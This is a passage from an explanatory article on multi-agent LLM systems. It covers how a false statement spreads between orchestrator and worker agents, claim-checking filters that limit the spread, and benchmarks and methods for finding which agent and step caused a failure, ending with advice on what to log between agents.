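The designs differed more in speed. In a chain, where each agent hands its work to the next, S(t) rose one agent at a time. In LangGraph and CrewAI, where a central agent directs the workers much like an orchestrator, S(t) jumped as soon as the central agent adopted the statement, because that agent then passed it to all the others. Teams that shared one conversation were also affected within about three steps.

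In the two frameworks with a central agent, a statement that started with that agent reached all the others. When it started with a worker, the rate was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Xie and colleagues conclude that the central agent blocks most errors from workers. However, if these rates are shares of the four agents, they are lower than the 25% that a single affected worker would produce. In many runs, the worker may not have adopted the statement, so the central agent would have had nothing to block.

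The contrast still fits the web-search cases. An orchestrator's false assumption could enter every instruction, while a sub-agent's mistake at first reached only one report.

Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign from the model. An error should grow when βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the communication network, which is larger when messages have more ways to circulate. It is 2 for a central agent with four workers and 4 for five agents that all read each other. It is 0 for a one-way chain, so the rule predicts no growth there, but in Xie and colleagues' test of a chain the tracked message reached 92% of the agents. The rule describes growth through repeated circulation, and a chain can carry an error to every agent in a single pass. They call the rule a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

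Their evidence that late corrections are harder is also weak. A correction at step 2 followed an average of 1.0 affected rounds, compared with 3.9 for a correction at step 6. This shows that more false material had built up by step 6, but not that the agents resisted the correction.

### Blocking a false claim between agents

To limit the spread, Xie and colleagues put a checking program between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets supported claims through and sends contradicted ones back to the agent that wrote them for a rewrite. For claims that are neither supported nor contradicted, the lightest setting only attaches a warning, the balanced setting checks those from influential agents, and the strict setting checks them all.

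| Protection | Final output free of the false statement | Output also usable | Tokens per usable, clean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Claim checks, cheapest | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim checks, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Claim checks, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |

The strict setting uses nearly three times as many tokens as the setting that uses the fewest, for a gain of five points. AGrail often kept the false statement out by stopping the work. When the program detected false claims but did not hold them back, only 3.1% of outputs were clean, compared with 2.2% without any protection.

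The program checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built, so it may do worse on subjects without such a reference. It might also approve GPT-5's request for the song *The Night We Met*, since the song exists and the user never called the titles books.

### The decisive step

Finding the source of a failure is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems. The other is Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialists in tasks such as browsing the web or reading files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

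The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would turn failure into success:

t* = min {t : the run fails as recorded, but succeeds if step t is corrected}.

The novel that GPT-5 took for a song gives a simple four-step trace.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would a correction here give the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for the release year of the song | Yes. The sub-agent would look for the novel. |
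| 2 | Sub-agent | Searches for the song and finds 2015 | There is no mistake to correct, since it follows the instruction. |
| 3 | Sub-agent | Reports 2015 | There is no mistake to correct. |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Gives the user 2015 | Yes, if it notices the mismatch and asks again. |

Steps 1 and 4 both qualify, and the decisive step is the earlier one, the instruction. The failure only becomes visible at step 4, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the final failure symptom. A developer who looked only at step 4 might add a check of the final answer without correcting the instruction that caused the failure.

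The definition relies on a thought experiment in which correcting the decisive step makes the later steps go right too. In practice, a sub-agent given a good instruction might still open the wrong page.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the first point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's job into account. Suppose a verifier in the song example has to compare the report with the user's question before step 4, and it approves the song. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the source is still the orchestrator's instruction, where the error began, but under Chen and colleagues' rule it is the verifier's approval, where the safeguard failed. A developer may want to fix both the instruction and the verifier.

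### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The original methods worked poorly. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the right agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%. Judging one step at a time worked best for identifying the right step, but was correct in 14.2% of cases. On the longest Magentic-One runs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to almost zero.

It is easier to score well on agent accuracy than on step accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

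Two methods from 2026 do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards along those links. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which divides the run into subtasks, writes a standard for each, and searches within the subtasks that fall short.

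| Method | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods | Average of both groups | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| CHIEF | Generated systems | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| FAMAS, an older method that repeats each run | Magentic-One | 62.1% | 41.4% |

Over all 184 runs, CHIEF's accuracy works out to about 77% for agents and 45% for steps. CHIEF therefore leads on agents and DeFA leads on steps, but they used different models, and CHIEF also had the correct answer to each task. FAMAS is the most accurate at identifying steps in Magentic-One runs, but it uses about 432,000 tokens per case there, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

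One of DeFA's cases shows why the links between steps help in finding the source of an error. A system had to count the films that two top-ten lists shared. At step 12, the web agent retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out and used the eleventh instead, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The comparison at step 16 looks plausible on its own, but a reader can find the mistake by checking it against the table from step 12.

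Better models explain part of the progress. When Deng and colleagues reran the original whole-log method with GLM-5.2, it identified the right agent in 62.5% of cases, but its step accuracy was still only 17.9%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same method chose a step within three steps of the labelled error in 72.8% of cases, slightly ahead of DeFA's 69.0%. That may be enough for a developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway.

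The source of an error remains hard to find in orchestrator systems with long traces. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used six models to test another method that follows dependencies. None of the models found the right step in more than 24.1% of the Magentic-One runs.

### High scores on artificial failures

Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), it has 12,326 failed runs, each made by introducing one error into a successful run, so no human has to judge which step was decisive. DeFA found the right step in up to 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs.

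These scores can overstate how well a method diagnoses failures. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that read the reasoning from one step at a time, without the task or any other step. It found the faulty step in 100% of runs from one system and 95% from another. Because it could not compare a step with earlier evidence, it must have relied on the step's wording alone.

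Language models trained on one system's labels learned a similar shortcut. They scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning text after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

Telltale wording may explain why errors seem much easier to find in Who&When Pro's single-agent runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves these runs out because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". The two systems with telltale wording are both single-agent systems, and they supply about 80% of the benchmark's single-agent text runs. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which uses natural failures, shows no such advantage for single agents. A method that could search the trace found the right step in 29.6% of runs by SWE-agent, a single agent, and 30.8% of Magentic-One runs. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

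### When several steps are valid causes

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents MP-Bench, rejects that assumption, arguing that people can have different, reasonable ideas of how a task should have been done. An analyst who expects an agent to search the web first may blame a different step than one who would accept starting with code.

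For MP-Bench, three annotators independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, so MP-Bench ranks steps by how many annotators chose them. A developer can start with the steps that all three blamed and treat the others as possible causes.

Language models matched the experts' range of views fairly well when the researchers sampled several answers from each model. In and colleagues conclude that the earlier near-random scores came from the benchmarks, not from the models' limits. The benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because DeFA and CHIEF greatly improved on the early scores while using the original single labels. Some of the disagreement also comes from what annotators are asked to do. MP-Bench lets them mark any number of steps and gives them no preferred view of the right approach. Chen and colleagues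 asked for a single step under a stated rule. Before any discussion, their annotators reached an agreement score of 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Some failures have several causes under any rule for identifying the source. In one Magentic-One run in *DCFA*, the web agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle at step 8. The orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and another agent invented a solution at step 12. Wang and colleagues judge that correcting step 8 or step 9 alone would not have fully fixed the result. They choose step 12 because a correction there would help most. Repairing only that step would still leave a web agent that returns incomplete information and an orchestrator that passes it on unchecked.

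### What the full trace adds

Other disputes arise because the log leaves out what an agent could see. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* gives an example in which a system breaks the user's requirement that a place be within a five-minute walk. Wang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the orchestrator failed to pass on the requirement at step 14 or the web agent ignored it at step 16. The exact text the web agent received would help settle this.

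Who&When mostly records what agents wrote. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from these logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs. It records each agent's full input, including its prompt and the messages it could see, along with its output and tool results. It also records the system's configuration and code, which the table calls "set-up". The figures are for the method that could search the trace.

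| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without set-up | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Using the full trace raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 13 percentage points, a 76% relative increase. Inputs affected this accuracy more than set-up did. Rerunning the system from a suspected step to test a correction added another three points, bringing accuracy to 33.3%.

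Even so, the method missed most of the decisive steps. On Magentic-One runs, its accuracy was 52% when the decisive step came in the last third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, often when the orchestrator was planning and assigning work. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until a later action fails, so the orchestrator's errors can be the hardest to trace even though they affect the most agents.

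### What to log between agents

The benchmarks and the earlier cases suggest recording every message both as sent and as received, because an instruction may change between the orchestrator's output and the sub-agent's input. For example, the software may shorten it or add a system prompt.

| Boundary | What to log | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to sub-agent | The orchestrator's full input, the exact instruction, and everything the sub-agent received | Whether the user mentioned a song or the orchestrator added it, and whether a requirement was lost |
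| Sub-agent to tool | The tool's name, the arguments, the raw result and any error | Whether a record was missing or the agent searched with the wrong identifier |
| Sub-agent to orchestrator | The exact report and the orchestrator's full input when it used the report | Whether the sub-agent left out a blocked page or the orchestrator ignored the warning |
| Any agent to verifier | The result, the evidence and standard supplied, the verdict and the reason | Whether the verifier lacked the user's question or applied the wrong standard |

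Each record also needs the agent's name, the model version, the step number, and an identifier that links an instruction to its tool calls, report and check. When sub-agents run in parallel, neighbouring lines in the log may belong to different subtasks. *CoLFA* (2026), another attribution method, uses the handoffs between agents to regroup related steps.

The log should include the state before and after any action that changes something, such as an edit to a file or a database. A developer can then tell whether a branch existed when the orchestrator issued an instruction to change it, and can restart the run from that point to test a correction.

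The developer should keep this log outside the agents' contexts, so raw traces don't crowd the orchestrator's context as they did in Garg's coding session.
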